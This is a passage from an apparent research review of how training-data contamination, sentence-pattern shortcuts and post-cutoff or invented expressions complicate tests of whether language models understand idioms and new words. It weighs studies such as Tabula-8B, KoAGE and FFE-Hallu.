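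To estimate how much the training on tables contributed, Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned the same Llama model on general instructions that included no tables. On 119 classification datasets, the original Llama scored 47.7%, the instruction-tuned version 58.6% and Tabula-8B 63.5%. They stress that the instruction-tuned model reaches 92% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. But always choosing the most common label would score about 57%, which the instruction-tuned model beats by only 1.6 points and Tabula-8B by 6.5. Their better argument is that eight of the ten datasets contributing most to the difference between these two models show signs of leakage.

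The clearest result comes from tasks that ask the model which quarter of the range a number falls in. The researchers gave the instruction-tuned model 10,000 examples of this answer format. Tabula-8B still beat it by 17.9 points on 12 datasets about share prices and other financial data, which websites copy widely, but the two models were level on the other 14 datasets. The researchers conclude that Tabula-8B's reported generalisation probably reflects memorised data and familiarity with the format. This is plausible, but they searched the corpus only for the datasets on which Tabula-8B did best. If its worst datasets were just as common there, leakage would explain much less.

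### Sentence patterns linked to subjects

Earlier training can also teach a model a shortcut even if it included none of the test items. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between a sentence's subject domain and its grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun. In their opening example, a model that has learned to answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense.

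They created such links deliberately by taking facts from a database based on Wikipedia and giving each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. For instance, a country always followed the words "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 examples and tested whether the models could still complete the facts.

To separate pattern from domain, they varied one while holding the other fixed. A prompt about a country could have the pattern for countries or the one for, say, musical genres. They also changed the words within a pattern, using synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same types, and wrote paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the pattern. These are the scores for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

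| Wording | Domain's own pattern | Another domain's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The facts are the same in both columns, so the drop from 0.94 to 0.40 must come from the change of wording and pattern. Antonyms do no more harm than synonyms, which suggests that the meaning of the linking words has little effect on the model. Paraphrases with an unfamiliar pattern lower the score by only 10 points, but a pattern that belongs to another domain lowers it by 54. In the authorship tests with reversed topics, a misleading cue also did far more damage than a missing one.

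The random words are a problem for the claim that grammar is responsible. They keep the domain's pattern, yet the score is only 0.13, so the model must also need some of the familiar words. Shaib and colleagues chose neutral wording to avoid giving away the domain, but this often leaves the pattern as the only sign of which fact the prompt asks for. If a prompt about Paris has the pattern for genres, "France" isn't obviously the right answer. The experiment shows that models readily learn links between patterns and domains, but some of the lower scores in the second column may not be mistakes.

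Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in existing models, using instruction templates from a public dataset. They counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it didn't. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet sentiment task, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both. This sorting would produce a gap even without a shortcut, because a prompt that failed in its original wording is likely to fail again with synonyms. The researchers also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since nobody outside the companies can confirm that those models trained on the dataset.

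### Searching the corpus and counting expressions

The most direct way to find out whether a model has met an expression is to search its pretraining text, but the developers of most leading models don't publish theirs. A search can also miss many passages that have the same content in different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such matches to test problems in the training data of Olmo 3, another open model. They compared embeddings to find candidates and had a language model judge them. They found at least one match for every problem in a set of short programming tasks and for 76% of the problems in a set from programming contests. They then tested the filters that developers normally use, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

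Removing the matches for particular test items might not be enough either. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When only 4 in 10,000 training items were reworded test items, which they estimate is a natural rate, scores on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points. They found no copies of that benchmark in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows how much such overlap could raise scores, not how much it inflated a published score. The effect also varied between benchmarks.

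For idioms, a search for exact strings would miss a test sentence that someone had reworded or translated. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) points out that translated test items can evade simple overlap checks. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of absence, as Gorla and Puduppully acknowledge of their own search.

When the pretraining text isn't available, researchers can count how often an expression appears in another large corpus, as Kurtyigit and colleagues did for their metaphorical verbs. In *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026) counted idioms in the web corpus enTenTen. They searched for dictionary forms, so that "kicked" counted as "kick", and added together the counts for the basic form and four variations, such as the passive and versions with an extra adjective or adverb. A search for the exact string "kick the bucket" would have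 missed most of these.

Such a count only estimates the model's exposure, because the two bodies of text differ. It is also a weak measure of how well the model learned the expression. Mi, Atefi and colleagues tracked idioms through a model's pretraining and found that frequency alone did not explain when the idioms' embeddings stabilized. The predictability of an idiom's last word also mattered, as did how much its separate words contributed to the figurative meaning. For idiom detection, a raw count has the further problem of combining literal and idiomatic uses, so "see stars" could be very common in a corpus that contains hardly any idiomatic examples of it.

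### Words newer than the model

Text written after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, can't have been in that data. If the text uses an old idiom, though, only the sentences are new. An article from last week may say that somebody kicked the bucket, but that phrase will have appeared in the model's training data. A test of unfamiliar expressions needs expressions coined after the cutoff.

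Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 new Korean words and phrases, dated each by its earliest recorded use, and tested 21 language models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. One of the words is an abbreviation for a sudden awkward silence, made from one syllable of each of three words. The models had to define a word from the word alone, define it with one example sentence, or choose it from four options to fill a gap. These are the average scores, in percent, for the 13 proprietary models:

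| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7 | 11.1 |
| Define it with one example | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Fill the gap | 91.1 | 83.3 |

One example sentence raises scores on the newer words by 20 points, so the models can infer some meanings from context. Even with an example, they define fewer than a third of those words correctly and score about 20 points higher on older words. Familiarity from pretraining probably explains part of that difference, but the newer words may also be harder to interpret.

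The gap-filling scores are much higher, and the models chose correctly 85.9% of the time even for words they couldn't define. A high score on a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence that a model knows an expression. *Stands to Reason* found the opposite mismatch with idioms, which models could define but not reliably detect.

The cutoff also doesn't cleanly separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In a closer analysis of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, presumably because little had been written about them by then. A word from just before the cutoff may therefore be almost as unfamiliar as one from just after it. The dates of first use are uncertain too. When a person checked 100 entries, 16% had an earlier use than the one on record. Kim and colleagues then searched further back, but a word may still have circulated before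 its first recorded use. For models without a published cutoff, they used the release month, which keeps seen words out of the newer group but puts some unseen words in the older one.

*CNeo-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on new Chinese expressions, and the best, Kimi K2.5, defined 67.74% of them correctly. The benchmark doesn't separate expressions that appeared before a model's training cutoff from those that appeared after it, so the score combines recall of training data with the ability to infer new meanings. It therefore can't show how well the model would define next year's slang. A test that does separate them needs new expressions regularly, since today's will be in the training data of later models.

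### Invented expressions

Inventing an expression avoids having to establish when it first appeared. Besides "to wink at Pringles", *Dancing with Deer* describes nine invented expressions, including "dance with the deer" (to have a deep conversation) and "drown the cables" (to overwhelm communication until clarity is lost). Given a definition and an example, GPT-4o correctly interpreted new uses of all ten. It did worse on questions that each combined several expressions, giving acceptable answers to seven out of ten. On the same questions, o1, a model built for reasoning, gave six acceptable answers.

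With only ten questions, the difference between seven and six is not meaningful. The marking was also subjective, because the researchers accepted any answer with a reasonable justification. On one question about dry cables and different species of deer, they marked both models wrong and all three human readers right, although the readers disagreed and one was unsure how to read the deer metaphor. The perfect score on single expressions is easier to interpret, but it shows only that GPT-4o could apply a definition.

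*FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs, presented without definitions. Two native speakers confirmed that none appeared in dictionaries or ordinary use. Each model was asked about each expression twice, once whether it was real and once whether it was fake. On average, GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the fakes as real, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 61.75% and Gemma 3 27B 83.25%. Asking a model whether it knows an expression is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether the expression is new to it.

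Averaging over the two questions is sensible because a model that always answered "yes", or always "no", would score 50%. But the answers often depended on which question was asked, and DeepSeek-V3 gave consistent verdicts on only 38.5% of the fakes. The test also contained no genuine idioms, so a model that called everything fake would get a perfect score.

Many of the fakes are also partly familiar. Some change one word of a real proverb. One, for example, replaces the moon with the sun in a saying that the moon won't stay behind the clouds. A model may accept the new version because it resembles the old one. GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of about half the categories, and Sharara and Abi Akl also used a language model to generate some of the idioms in IdiomX. Expressions generated by a language model may follow patterns familiar to other models, even when the exact words are new.

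Neither test with invented expressions requires the model to decide whether a phrase is literal or idiomatic in a given sentence. Such a test could define "drown the cables", then use it both for a flood of contradictory emails and for a burst pipe in a room full of wiring. Both sentences would have the same definition, so the model would have to use the context to tell them apart. The topic would still need to vary, because a model could otherwise learn from a few examples that office stories are idiomatic and plumbing stories are literal.
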